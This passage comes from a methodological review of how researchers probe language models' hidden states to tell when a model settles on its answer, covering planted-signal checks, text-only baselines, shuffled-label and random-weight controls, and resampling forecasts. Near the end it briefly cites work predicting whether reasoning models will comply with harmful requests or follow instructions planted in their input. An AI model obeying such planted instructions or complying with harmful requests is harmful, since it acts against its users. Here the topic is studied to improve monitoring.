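The logical deduction result is weaker evidence than the others. Only 61 runs had a distractor before the answer, and Han and colleagues had chosen a minimum of 150 in advance. They therefore used a fallback set that includes positions after the model had named the answer.

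The final answer scores slightly above chance in the first row, by .035, which is hard to interpret. With 353 positions, the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) is about .021, so the excess is 1.7 standard errors. Han and colleagues had decided to count the final answer as readable only at three or more standard errors above chance, so any accuracy below about .248 would have counted as unreadable. The second row has a similar excess, .045, but more positions, so the excess is 3.45 standard errors and the final answer counts as readable.

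However, the argument for a stricter chance level also applies to the final answer. If the next mention is never the final answer, a probe that could decode the next mention and had learned to avoid it would score 1/(K − 1) on the final answer without any other information about it. The final-answer accuracy is below that level in every row of the table. So the small excesses over the looser chance level, including the one that passed the test, may not reflect any information about what the model will conclude. Using the stricter level for both targets would raise the gap in the first row to about .75.

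The high score for the next mention is less surprising than the low score for the final answer, because all the figures in the table come from late in the network, and the last layer one token before a name has to produce that name. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the Qwen3.5-4B test at four earlier layers. At layer 16 neither target was readable (.204 for the next mention and .173 for the final answer). At layer 20 the next mention rose to .906 and stayed above .9 in later layers, while the final answer never exceeded .212. The separation is not limited to the last of the 32 layers.

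They also trained probes on shuffled next-mention labels and at random positions in the same runs, and these probes did no better than guessing. Such controls go back to *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), which trained probes on random labels, so any success had to come from the probe's own learning.

### Could the probe have found the final answer?

A probe may score low because the information is missing or because the probe can't detect it. To tell these apart, Han and colleagues added the correct candidate's vector to each hidden state, retrained the probe, and checked how strong the addition had to be before the probe could detect the final answer.

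| Model, on DecisionDepth | Nothing added | About 1/30 strength | 1/10 strength | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | .221 | .249 | .317 | .975 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | .240 | .217 | .289 | .867 |

In both models, the planted answer was more readable than the natural one even at a tenth of full strength. For Llama, planting a signal at a thirtieth of full strength scored lower than planting none, which gives an idea of the noise in these numbers. At full strength, accuracy was about the same as for the natural next mention. So on these puzzles, the signal for the next mention looks about full strength, and the signal for the final answer looks close to zero.

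A planted signal is a useful test because a method that never raises a false alarm may also never detect anything. In *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested whether internal signals about how a network processes an image help predict its errors, beyond what its outputs reveal. In artificial data where the internal signals could not help, one kind of probe reported an improvement in 308 of 600 evaluations. Changing how they chose the final version of each probe removed these false alarms. But when they planted a weak signal, the repaired comparison missed it in all 20 attempts in each of two settings. A different statistical test detected it in about half of the attempts.

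The planted-signal results on DecisionDepth have limits too. The probe compares hidden states with candidate vectors, so a planted candidate vector should be the easiest kind of signal for it to find. The test gives little evidence about whether the probe would detect a final answer stored in some other form. The control was weaker still on logical deduction, where the probe found the signal at full strength but not at one-tenth strength, so its low final-answer score there is hard to interpret.

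### The opposite result on exam questions

Han and colleagues also ran the comparison on a reasoning model and found the reverse. They gave Qwen3-8B questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and let it think before answering. The final answer was the letter the model eventually gave, whether or not it was correct. For each position in the reasoning, the next mention was the first option letter in the following 64 tokens. They tested every position where there was a next mention and it differed from the final answer.

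The probe was different as well. It was the attention probe that Boppana and colleagues had used to read answers early on similar questions, and it combines the hidden states from all earlier positions instead of reading only one. Han and colleagues report its lift, which is its accuracy minus the score from always choosing the most common letter:

| Layer | Lift for the next mention | Lift for the final answer |
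|---|---|---|
| 22 | .230 | .628 |
| 31 | .173 | .576 |

Both targets were readable across the 467 questions, but the final answer was much easier to read. The difference was nearly the same in all three training runs at both layers, between −.419 and −.382.

The final answer was also readable before the model had referred to any option by its letter, with a lift of .402 (interval .321 to .480). The next-word explanation can't account for this, because the next letter mentioned was never the final answer at those positions. Output-locking in its usual form can't either, because the analysis did not select positions by their distance from the final answer. Ruling out the next letter mentioned wouldn't be enough, since with four options that raises the expected score only from a quarter to a third.

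Han and colleagues ran several further analyses, chosen after they saw the main result, which suggest that the probe detected information about the model's own answer. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8 percent of the time and the correct answer 11.5 percent of the time. Copying the most recently mentioned letter gave a lift of only .175. In questions with usable positions before and after the first mention of the final answer, accuracy was already .731 before that mention and .900 after it.

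This is good evidence that the answer was readable early on these questions, but it doesn't show that the model had committed to it. A model can also discuss an option's content before giving its letter, so someone reading only the text might have been able to predict the answer at some of those positions.

The sizes of the two lifts are hard to compare because the targets differ in difficulty. The final answer stays the same throughout a run, so a probe can keep giving the same prediction, whereas the next mention keeps changing. Predicting the best single letter for each question at every position would get the next mention right only 57.7 percent of the time. Dividing each lift by the largest lift possible gives .324 for the next mention and .868 for the final answer at layer 22. This leaves their order unchanged but doesn't remove the difference in difficulty.

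### Why the two results are hard to compare

The two experiments don't establish that Qwen3-8B plans its answer while Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B don't, because they also differ in the task, positions, type of probe, prompt, chance levels, definition of the next mention, and whether the model's thinking mode was on. Any of these differences might have reversed the order.

Han and colleagues tried to resolve this by running two models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-8B, on DecisionDepth and MMLU under the second set of rules. On DecisionDepth, the attention probes for the next mention did not train properly in either model, so half of the design has no usable results.

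On MMLU, Qwen3.5-4B also showed the final answer more strongly than the next mention, with a difference in lift of −.356 at layer 19. The same model had given the opposite order on DecisionDepth, so differences between models can't fully explain why the order varies. This result is exploratory because Han and colleagues wrote new rules for it after an earlier training check had failed. At a deeper layer the average difference was −.108, but in one of the three training runs the final-answer probe had not learned properly, and the difference in that run had the opposite sign.

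The task is a plausible cause. MMLU is one of the knowledge tasks on which Xu and colleagues found early answer signals, while DecisionDepth is closer to their procedural tasks, which showed almost none. A model can answer many exam questions from memory, but Llama-3.1-8B scored at chance on the DecisionDepth puzzles when it had to answer directly, so it apparently needed to write out the steps.

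The type of probe may also matter. In a separate test, Han and colleagues used their small probe to look for the final answer at the end of an MMLU prompt, before any reasoning. It scored .266, where chance was .250. In their first version of this test, the probe could not find a planted signal, so they redesigned it to read the answer's position in the list of options. It then recovered a position planted at a tenth of full strength 88.2 percent of the time. That makes the low score on the natural states more credible, but a probe with access to the whole prefix might still have found something.

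Chance level is also harder to set on real exam questions than on puzzles with symmetric candidates, because models tend to go through options in order, which makes some next options more common than others. In another experiment, which used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a probe at the token before a non-final option scored .794 for that option and .303 for the final answer. A probe trained on shuffled next-option labels scored .426, above the .333 expected from guessing among three options. Using .426 as the chance level still leaves a gap of .332. The result resembles the one from DecisionDepth, but Han and colleagues did not count it as a replication because a control had failed.

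### Which runs the DecisionDepth result covers

The first step of the check removes about two thirds of the correct runs. Qwen3.5-4B named a distractor in 883 of its roughly 1,026 correct runs, but it did so before naming the right answer in only 353. The headline result therefore describes only those 353 runs. In most of the others, the model named the right answer first.

The remaining runs may be the ones in which the model was least settled, since a model that already had the answer would be less likely to mention a wrong candidate first. This selection probably has the opposite effect from output-locking, because it favors runs in which the final answer is hard to read early. The low score of .221 shouldn't be taken as typical of the model's reasoning on these puzzles, or of reasoning in general.

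Keeping only correct runs causes a different problem, because it excludes any run in which the model names a distractor and sticks with it as the final answer. Without such runs, it is impossible to tell how often a mentioned option becomes the final answer. This makes little difference for Qwen3.5-4B, which had hardly any wrong runs. But Llama-3.1-8B solved only 51.1 percent of its puzzles even with written reasoning, so its result leaves out nearly half of them.

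In correct runs, the model's answer matches the puzzle's solution, so these runs can't distinguish a probe that reads the model's choice from one that computes the solution itself. The MMLU experiment avoided this problem by keeping the runs the model got wrong.

Correct and incorrect runs can also differ internally. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) used activation patching to find hidden states that could lead a model to the correct answer. These states also occurred in incorrect runs, but they were much denser in correct ones. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect run, the correct run has the higher density 82 percent of the time, so results from correct runs can't be assumed to apply to incorrect ones.

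Other studies have their own selection biases. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* drops runs in which the model could already answer correctly without any reasoning, the runs most likely to have been settled from the start. It also shows that a model can hold a temporary answer that is neither the name it is about to write nor the one it will finally give. When the researchers interrupted a model partway through, it sometimes gave a confident answer that it would have abandoned had it continued. The two-probe check doesn't separate such a guess from the final answer unless the guess happens to be the next candidate named.

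Some outputs do not allow this check. A couplet, for example, usually contains its rhyme word once and none of the alternatives the model did not choose, so the next candidate and the final one never differ. Researchers who study rhymes have to look well before the end of the line or intervene on the model.

### Swapping one state for another

Han and colleagues also tried to change what the model wrote. In each DecisionDepth run, they took the layer-20 hidden state from just before the model named one candidate and put it in place of the state just before it named another. In 70.0 percent of 397 cases the model then named the first candidate instead. Several comparisons show what was responsible:

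| Replacement state | Model names the swapped-in candidate | Model names the original candidate |
|---|---|---|
| None | .000 | .998 |
| From before a mention of another candidate | .700 | .277 |
| From a random position in the same run | .086 | .524 |
| From before another mention of the same candidate | .006 | .982 |
| Random noise of the same size | .003 | .990 |

The effect depended on the candidate's identity, since noise did almost nothing and a state from a second mention of the same candidate did not change the name. But this success is close to what one would expect, because a state just before a name must carry what the later layers need to produce it.

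The final answer changed in only .005 of the swapped cases, against .003 without a swap, a difference of about one run in 397. The swap could make the model bring up a different candidate and still reach the same conclusion, which fits the idea that naming a candidate and choosing it are separate.

This result doesn't show whether the final answer was already settled or the model worked it out correctly afterward. The swap altered only one state at one layer. The puzzle was still in the prompt, and Qwen3.5-4B almost always solves these puzzles, so it had ample opportunity to recover from an odd mention. Han and colleagues also call the experiment exploratory, and they did not decide beforehand how large a change in the final answer would count as meaningful.

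An earlier attempt to push the hidden states toward a chosen candidate gave no usable result. Before interpreting it, Han and colleagues tested the push at the point where the model was about to write its answer, and it changed the answer in none of 400 cases. The push did affect the model, since it changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases at distractor positions. But because it couldn't change an answer that was about to appear, its failure to change one earlier can't show whether the answer was already determined. They therefore drew no conclusion from it.

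### When a probe fails to train

In the missing half of the model comparison, some probes failed to train. For Qwen3.5-4B on DecisionDepth, only 2 of the 12 attention probes for the next mention had improved on their training data by the end of a full trial. For Qwen3-8B, one probe at each layer finished training with a larger error than it started with. Someone who looked only at the accuracy of such probes could be misled into reporting that the hidden states contain no information about the next mention.

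That would be hard to believe. On the same type of puzzle, the small probe had predicted the next mention from Qwen3.5-4B with 96.6 percent accuracy. The attention probes' task was harder, because they had to predict mentions up to 64 tokens away and the model was in its thinking mode, but a model must have some information about a name just before writing it. Han and colleagues blame the probe, its training, or the way these combined with the labels, and they published no accuracies for the failed cases.

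A probe can also train without obvious trouble and still miss information that another probe finds. Boppana and colleagues trained several probes on DeepSeek-R1's answers to exam questions with four options. Their attention probe scored 87.98 percent, while a linear probe that read one token's state at a time scored 31.85 percent, barely more than an attention probe trained on random labels (28.24 percent). The answer was apparently not available at every token, but the attention probe could use the whole prefix and found it. The training settings mattered as much as the design. With a learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) one hundred times smaller, the same attention probe scored about 25.5 percent.

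## Adding cases without the event and text-only baselines

The two-probe check addresses one rival explanation for an early signal, that it reflects the word the model is about to write. It doesn't measure how often the same signal occurs when no answer follows, or show whether someone reading the text could have made the same prediction. To find out, researchers need comparison cases in which the event never happens and a predictor that uses only the text, not the hidden states.

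### Mentions that come to nothing

In the slide experiment, the no-movement cases came from trials in which the computer changed the picture. A reasoning model supplies its own, because it often works toward a candidate, names it and then drops it. Suppose a researcher wants to know when a model settles on its answer to an exam question, and has sampled many runs per question. A matched no-event control could work like this:

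1. Set zero at the first statement of the final answer in each run.
2. In other runs on the same question, find places where the model names an option in similar words, after a similar number of tokens, and later abandons it. Set zero there too.
3. At the same offsets before both kinds of zero, have the same kind of probe predict the option named at zero.
4. Compare the two curves.

For the writer who wavers between A and B, the curves would be identical. With a switching rate of 0.1, a probe is right 66 percent of the time five steps before either the answer or a candidate the writer goes on to drop. The early rise therefore doesn't depend on the writer answering. If the writer instead stops switching ten steps before it answers, the probe is right 100 percent of the time at each of those ten steps, but still only 66 percent of the time five steps before a dropped candidate. The gap between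 the curves is due to the writer's commitment to an answer.

The researcher can also train a classifier to tell the two kinds of run apart at each offset, as in the slide experiment. For the original writer, the classifier would stay at chance, because stopping is random and the text contains no sign of it beforehand. With a real model, it helps to train a simple classifier on the text alone as well. If that classifier can tell the runs apart hundreds of tokens before the event, the runs are probably badly matched.

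Published controls of this kind are looser. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) tests whether a model choosing between "a" and "an" already has the following word in its hidden state. The control uses similar Wikipedia contexts and the same filtering, but replaces the article with a randomly selected token. In late layers, the probe predicted the following word much better at real articles than at random tokens, and its top-five agreement with the model at real articles peaked at around 90 percent. But a random token differs from an article in grammar as well as in whether the next sound matters. Positions before "the" would be a closer match, since a noun phrase follows there too and its first sound doesn't affect the spelling of "the".

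Ma and Rui use continuations of general text as a negative control for their rhyme probes. This control has a similar weakness, because couplets also differ from general text in having short lines and a small set of likely endings. A closer control would be second lines that the model writes for the same first line without being asked to rhyme.

### Earlier positions and shuffled labels

A control taken from earlier in the same run is likely to mislead in a transformer, as it did in brain recordings, because the hidden states reflect how much text the model has already processed.

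Position can even predict content. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had four models write 500 stories each and tried to predict what kind of event would come next. For all four models, a predictor given only the number of sentences and tokens written so far did better than one given no information.

Shuffling the labels is another easy control. The researcher assigns the outcomes to the runs at random, retrains the probe and checks that its accuracy falls to chance. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the training or the testing. But shuffling breaks every link between state and outcome, including any that the alignment created. The random walker therefore passes this test, since five steps before the flash its position identifies the light 86 percent of the time with the true labels and 50 percent of the time with shuffled ones.

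Probes trained on shuffled labels also don't always fall to chance. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Jan Kirin trained probes to pick the best of several finished answers, where guessing would succeed 28 percent of the time. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 33 and 42 percent, and Kirin did not find out why. One early-layer probe scored 40 percent, which was 12 points above guessing but only 6 points above its own shuffled control.

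### What a reader could tell from the text

A text-only baseline predicts the same target as the probe from the same prefix, cut at the same character. If it does as well as the probe, the probe has not found a plan beyond what the text reveals.

Jung and colleagues ran this comparison on their stories. A language model divided the stories into 23,355 events and labeled each by whether it changed something within a character, between characters, or in the world of the story. At the end of each event, a probe predicted the labels of later events. The main text-only baselines were linear classifiers on embeddings, which are lists of 3,072 numbers that a separate Google model computes from a text. One used a single embedding of the whole prefix, and the other used the average of the embeddings of its parts.

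The scores below are average precision for the next event. Average precision is high when the positions that lead to a given kind of event rank highest. The last column shows the score from ignoring the input.

| Model | Hidden states | Better of the two main text readers | Last three sentences only | Length only | No input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | .701 | .611 | .622 | .541 | .472 |
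| Qwen3.5-27B | .643 | .602 | .609 | .520 | .430 |
| Gemma-4-31B | .754 | .673 | .653 | .590 | .473 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | .656 | .575 | .590 | .513 | .466 |

The probes beat every reader here, but from the second event onward, no probe significantly beat both main readers. In all four models, probes still beat the no-input score at least four events ahead. Two events ahead, OLMo's probe led the no-input score by .141, but its lead over the better reader was .027, with an interval that included zero. Without the text baseline, these results would look like evidence of planning four events ahead. They fit equally well with a story whose unresolved conflicts make some developments more likely than others, which a reader can also see.

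When a probe beats a text-only baseline, the result is harder to interpret than when it ties. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that the hidden state at the first step of reasoning predicts whether the answer will be right with an AUC of 0.787, which is 0.197 higher than that of a classifier that counts words in that step. The paper takes a positive gap to mean that the states hold information "absent from text". That can't be right if "text" means the whole prefix, because the hidden state is computed from the prefix and can't add information to it. The gap could arise because word counts miss much of what the step says, and because the hidden state also depends on the question, which the step may not repeat.

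The comparison therefore measures how easily each predictor can extract the information. A strong enough text-only predictor, which at the extreme could be a copy of the model itself, may always match the hidden states. A researcher can claim that the states beat a specific text-only predictor, and the claim is stronger when that predictor is better. It also helps to run a text-only predictor before recording any hidden states, because a target that even a crude one can predict is a poor choice for a study of planning.

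### Two answers to the same question

Kirin's main experiment, which predicts from the first 48 tokens of reasoning whether an answer will be right, shows how much depends on the reader. The questions were logic problems with three options. The probe beat both a word-counting classifier and the model's confidence in the tokens it had written. Then Kirin fine-tuned two language models to read the same text:

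| Predictor, first set of questions | AUC |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the written tokens | 0.515 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.552 |
| Word and character counts | 0.641 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.758 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.770 |

The DeBERTa score varies with the labeling and the question set. When Kirin labeled each run by its first answer instead of its last, DeBERTa's score fell to 0.523 and the probe's rose to 0.777. But on a second set of 1,164 questions, labeled by first answer from the start, DeBERTa scored 0.701 and the probe 0.683. So the probe's apparent advantage over the text depended on which reader Kirin tried. Jung and colleagues did not fine-tune their readers, and their next-event advantage might shrink if they did.

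The probe could also have succeeded by recognizing hard questions. On the second set, a baseline that used token confidence and six facts about the question, such as its length and the number of reasoning steps it needs, reached 0.681. Adding the hidden states raised this to 0.734, but the interval for the gain ran from −0.006 to 0.109.

A probe can get a high AUC from question difficulty alone. Suppose an easy question gets nine right answers and one wrong, and a hard question gets one right and nine wrong. A probe that detects only which question was asked gives all ten easy runs the same high score and all ten hard runs the same low score. Of the 100 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, it orders 81 correctly and one incorrectly. It ties on the other 18 because both answers are to the same question, and its AUC is 0.90.

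Comparing runs from the same prompt is therefore the stronger test. Difficulty, topic and everything else in the prompt are the same for both runs, so any success must come from what the model wrote afterward. On the second set, Kirin's probe gave the correct answer the higher score in 74 percent of 73 held-out pairs (interval 64 to 83), compared with 52 percent for the baseline with the question facts. So some signal survived, but it was also in the visible text, since the word-counting reader scored 75 percent on these pairs and DeBERTa 72 percent.

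Kirin then looked at what the signal tracked. In 78 percent of a larger collection of 237 pairs, the wrong answer came earlier in its run than the right answer did in its own. The probe was right in 76 percent of those pairs and 52 percent of the rest, so it may mostly have detected runs that would soon reach an answer. The same test gave 53 percent on grade-school math and 57 percent on a second version of the model, and neither result was clearly different from chance.

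In a smaller analysis, Kirin trained a probe on the same early states to predict which option the model would eventually choose, rather than whether its answer would be right. On 155 runs that ended in a wrong answer, the probe picked the correct option 70 percent of the time and the model's own choice 17 percent. In pairs of runs on the same question that ended in different options, it followed each run's own choice 54 percent of the time, which is within the range of chance. The probe had apparently learned to read the correct option from the states, and that option is also the model's choice whenever the model is right. Han and colleagues found the reverse on exam questions, where their probe followed the model's own wrong answers. However, Kirin's probe averaged the states over the whole prompt as well as the 48 new tokens, which would dilute any difference between two runs.

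Same-prompt comparison also has limits. The two runs have identical states at the last token of the prompt, so a probe scores exactly 50 percent there even if the prompt has almost settled the outcome. The comparison also needs questions on which the model gives both outcomes, and these are the questions where the outcome was least settled by the prompt. Kirin's 73 pairs came from only 43 questions.

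### The path the model didn't take

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for the route a model considers and rejects, which never appears in the output. Gemma-4-31B read the rules of a small maze-like graph with rewards and replied with one letter, A or B. Sion used a probe on the state just before the reply to try to identify which of six possible stops came second on the branch the model did not choose.

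Sion replaced the original target, the last stop on the rejected branch, before the experiment began. A text check had shown that in all 300 pilot graphs this stop had the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so anyone could find it without following a path.

The graphs came in pairs that differed in the rejected branch, and a pair counted as a success only if both answers were right. Independent guesses would get both right in 1 of 36 pairs, or 0.028. On 293 pairs, the probe scored 0.020. A baseline that used seven simple features of the text and the model's choice, without hidden states or path tracing, scored 0.195. Comparing the probe with chance alone would not have shown that the text gave partial clues to the answer.

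The failure is weak evidence about Gemma, because the probe could not find even stops that the prompt spelled out. It compared the hidden state with fixed vectors for arbitrary labels. When Sion instead took each label's vector from the place where the model read it in the prompt, the score rose to 0.688. But a decoder could use another shortcut, because only two stops lay at that depth, one on each branch. It could identify the chosen stop and name the other, a strategy that scored 0.818.

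The last design removed the shortcut by using matched pairs of graphs. The rejected branch now split in two, with one path leading to a reward and the other to a dead end, and the two graphs in a pair swapped these outcomes. Both graphs had the same model choice, the same list of labels and bit-for-bit identical vectors for the two candidate labels. A decoder that used only these had to give the same answer for both graphs, so it could be right at most half the time.

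Sion scored each graph separately against a chance level of 0.5. The original plan was to count a pair as a success if both answers were right, and to treat 0.25 as chance. But a decoder that has no information about the right answers and always gives opposite answers in the two graphs gets both right half the time. In a simulation of such a decoder, the planned test gave a false positive every time.

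The probe reached 0.521, with p = 0.18, so guessing would score at least this high in about one experiment out of five or six. The same probing method could pick out a stop on the chosen branch from twelve options (0.886) and identify the chosen branch's continuation (0.756). These positive controls serve the same purpose as Han and colleagues' planted signals, and they make the 0.521 result more informative than the original 0.020. It is still weak evidence that the information was absent, and Sion treats it as exploratory. When the swapped rules came before the candidate labels in the prompt, so that the labels' vectors could reflect them, the score was 0.703.

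### Dead salmon and random directions

Planning studies that try every layer and offset and report the best result risk mistaking chance for a real effect. In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because they had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. *Why2Speak* avoids part of this risk by choosing the layer within the training data.

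Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, propose running an analysis on a network that can't contain the mechanism in question, such as the same architecture with random weights. With B random copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real model) / (B + 1).

They trained probes to read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT. Probes on every layer scored well above chance, but no layer's score was statistically distinguishable from those of 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only the middle layers scored higher than the copies. The words themselves carry much of this information, and much of it remains after passing through random layers.

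The same control could help date when a model's plan for its output forms. A researcher would feed the real model's finished runs through a randomly initialized copy and plot the probe's accuracy backward from the answer. The copy played no part in choosing the answer, so if its curve also rises early, the topic of the text and the alignment are enough to produce a rise. Unlike shuffled labels, this control leaves persistence in place. However, beating it is only weak evidence of an early plan, because a trained network could do so just by representing the text better.

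Interventions also need a random control, since any large enough push on the hidden states may change the output. Jung and colleagues pushed OLMo's states along their probe's direction for events between characters, and compared this with an equal push in a random direction. At the second-highest strength, the share of such events rose by 17 points with a positive push and fell by 24 with a negative one. The random push also lowered the share, but its effect differed significantly from those of both the positive and negative pushes.

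In Gemma, pushes in both directions lowered the share, by 12 and 14 points at a middle strength, because most of the stories became incoherent. Random pushes of the same size left the stories coherent. Anyone who had tried only the negative direction, with a random push as the control, could have mistaken the damage for successful steering.

| Control | Explanation it can exclude | What it leaves open |
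|---|---|---|
| Matched mentions that the model later drops | The topic simply persists before any mention | Other differences between kept and dropped candidates |
| Shuffled labels | The probe memorized its training data | Alignment, and clues in the text |
| Text-only reader of the same prefix | The signal is as easy to get from the text, for that reader | A better reader might catch up |
| Two runs of the same prompt | Difficulty, topic, or a solution readable from the prompt | Clues in what the model wrote since |
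| Matched prompts with one fact swapped | Reconstruction from whatever stayed the same | Other ways of using the changed text |
| Random weights | The words and the architecture are enough | The trained model may only represent the text better |
| Random and opposite directions | Any push of that size has the same effect | Whether the model normally uses the direction |

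## Predicting forward from unfinished text

The checks so far all start from finished runs, so the researcher already knows that an answer came and where. Forward prediction does not use this knowledge. The researcher cuts a text off partway, has the model complete it many times, and tests whether a probe at the cut predicts how the completions end. For the random walker, the equivalent test is how well its position at an arbitrary moment predicts the next light.

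Language models suit this test better than brains do because researchers can restart a model from exactly the same prefix as often as needed, but cannot return a person to an earlier brain state.

### Resampling from a prefix

The check has five steps:

1. Choose the positions before looking at how any run ends, for example every 100th token or the end of every sentence.
2. Cut the text at each position and let the model continue it to the end, say 50 times, with its normal sampling settings.
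3. Count the outcomes. If 35 continuations end in A, 10 in B, and 5 hit the length limit without an answer, the estimated outcome distribution is 70, 20 and 10 percent.
4. Train a probe to predict this distribution from the hidden state at the cut, and test it on questions it has not seen.
5. Give a text-only predictor the same prefixes for comparison.

Continuations without an answer count as an outcome here, whereas an output-locked plot leaves them out.

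The counts give only estimates of the probabilities. If an outcome has true probability p and the researcher draws n continuations, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 50 continuations and a probability of 50 percent, that is about 7 percentage points. For cases where every continuation gives the same answer, the last column below shows the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the probability of a different answer.

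| Continuations | Error at 50% | Error at 90% | Possible chance of another answer if all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 points | 9.5 points | 26% |
| 50 | 7.1 points | 4.2 points | 6% |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 2.1 points | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 0.9 points | 0.3% |

Ten unanimous continuations are therefore weak evidence that a model has committed.

Sampling noise can also look like a sudden decision. Suppose the true probability of A stays at 50 percent throughout a text. With 10 continuations per position, the estimates at two neighboring positions differ by 30 points or more about 26 percent of the time. With 50 continuations, they differ by that much about 0.4 percent of the time.

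Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, tested how much of the movement in such curves is noise by resampling two 8-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice questions, with up to 1,000 continuations at a time. The disagreement between independent batches shrank almost exactly in proportion to one over the square root of the batch size, as the formula predicts. With enough samples, most of the jitter disappeared, leaving long, nearly flat stretches separated by a few real jumps. Sampling at widely spaced positions can miss those jumps. With 30 continuations, the error near them more than doubled when the spacing grew from 4 to 16 tokens.

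### A good forecast does not drift

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) proves that an exact forecast of the final outcome has no predictable trend. The forecast at any moment already averages over everything that might happen next, so the next forecast, on average, equals the current one.

Suppose a model answers A in 60 percent of its runs on some question and B in the rest. The exact forecast for A starts at 60 percent. Averaged over all runs, it stays at 60 percent at every later token, provided finished runs keep their final value of 100 or 0. If we sort the runs by how they ended, the average climbs from 60 to 100 percent in the A runs and falls from 60 to 0 in the B runs. The climb is guaranteed however the model arrives at its answers, because we picked those runs for ending in A.

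We can therefore test a probe by averaging its forecasts for A over all runs, without sorting them. If the average rises along the text, the probe is miscalibrated at some positions. Accuracy can improve even if the average stays constant, here from 60 to 100 percent, as the forecasts for individual runs move toward 0 or 100.

### Why the continuations have to be sampled

Greedy decoding always continues a prefix the same way, so any given outcome has a probability of 0 or 100 percent after that prefix, and there is no distribution to estimate.

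In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied commitment in nine models on seven benchmarks, using greedy decoding. They passed hidden states through each model's own output layer to get a probability for the correct answer, and counted the model as committed once this exceeded 30 percent. On average, this measure of commitment matched whether the answer had appeared in the text at 61.9 percent of steps. The mismatches help show when the correct answer becomes readable from the hidden states. But greedy decoding had already fixed each run's answer at the prompt, so they can't show when a model chose between answers that were still possible.

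It does no harm if the text that gets cut up came from greedy decoding, as long as the continuations are sampled.

### One word can settle the answer

The resampling method comes from Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They had GPT-3.5 write one greedy answer to each question. At every token, they listed the alternatives with a probability of at least 5 percent, sampled 30 continuations from each, and weighted the final answers by how likely the model was to write that text. This took about a million tokens per question, so they analyzed only about 30 questions for most of their seven tasks.

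In one example, the right answer was the actress Robin Tunney, and this was also the most common final answer through the first 33 tokens. At token 34 the model wrote "Mia", and from then on almost all continuations ended in "Mia Sara". Continuations with "Robin" in that position ended in "Robin Tunney" instead. Under ordinary sampling, the choice between the two names would be random, so even a perfect probe one token earlier could only give the probability of each.

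A statistical test for sudden changes found at least one in 63 percent of the questions on a letter-joining task, 43 percent on MMLU exam questions, 27 percent on grade-school math, 7 percent on stories and none on a coin-flip task. In most of the remaining cases, the continuations strongly favored one answer throughout. So by a forward measure, GPT-3.5's answer was often nearly fixed before it wrote anything.

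Uncertainty about the next word is a poor substitute for resampling. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) samples 16 completions at each of 128 line breaks in one long math solution by OLMo-3.1-32B-Think. In the first quarter of the text, the share of completions with the right answer ranged from 62 to 100 percent. In the later part it stayed at 100 percent, but next-word uncertainty was still often high because several wordings would work.

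### Can a probe forecast the outcome?

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict these outcome distributions from Llama-3.2-3B's hidden states. They scored the probes by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted and estimated distributions are identical. The best probe scored 0.11, compared with 0.85 for always naming the most common answer. A probe on Gemma-2-2B's hidden states for the same text scored 0.19 at the same layer. Zur and colleagues suggest that Llama's states may carry information about its future answers beyond what the words convey.

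The comparison with Gemma is a text-only baseline, so the gap shows only that the information is easier to get from Llama's states than from Gemma's.

A more serious problem is that the study used only ten questions, and the probe was tested on held-out token positions that apparently came from the same ten texts as the training positions. Outcome distributions barely change over long stretches of text, and neighboring hidden states resemble each other. A probe could therefore score well by identifying which stretch of a training text a hidden state came from. Holding out whole questions would prevent this.

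Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, did hold out whole prompts. They studied four reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and six either-or behaviors, such as whether the model complies with a harmful request or follows an instruction planted in its input. They sampled ten responses to each prompt and ten continuations after every sentence of each response. A linear probe predicted the behavior's probability from the hidden state at the end of each sentence. Across the 24 combinations of model and behavior, the probe identified the more likely outcome 64 to 91 percent of the time, and its accuracy was above 70 percent in 20 of them.

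Its estimates were typically off by 10 to 20 points on the three free-form behaviors and 20 to 30 on the three multiple-choice ones. Part of this error comes from noise in the labels. When the true probability is 50 percent, a label based on ten continuations is off by 12 points on average, so even a perfect probe would seem to make errors of that size.

With so few continuations, some of the reported detail may also be due to chance. In one example, the probability of complying was 70 percent for a response that began "Okay, so I need to" and 40 percent for one that began "Alright, so I need to". If each figure comes from ten continuations, the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors.

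The baselines were random guessing and the average for each behavior. Neither shows how much the probe gained from recognizing the prompt, so comparing prefixes from the same prompt would have been a stricter test.

Kortukov and colleagues also trained a probe only on the final answers, where the behavior is already in the text. It predicted the outcome from earlier sentences much less well than the probe trained throughout the response, although the gap narrowed in the last third of the reasoning. A probe trained close to the output can therefore miss an earlier signal that takes a different form, which would make the plan appear to form too late, the opposite of the time-locking error.

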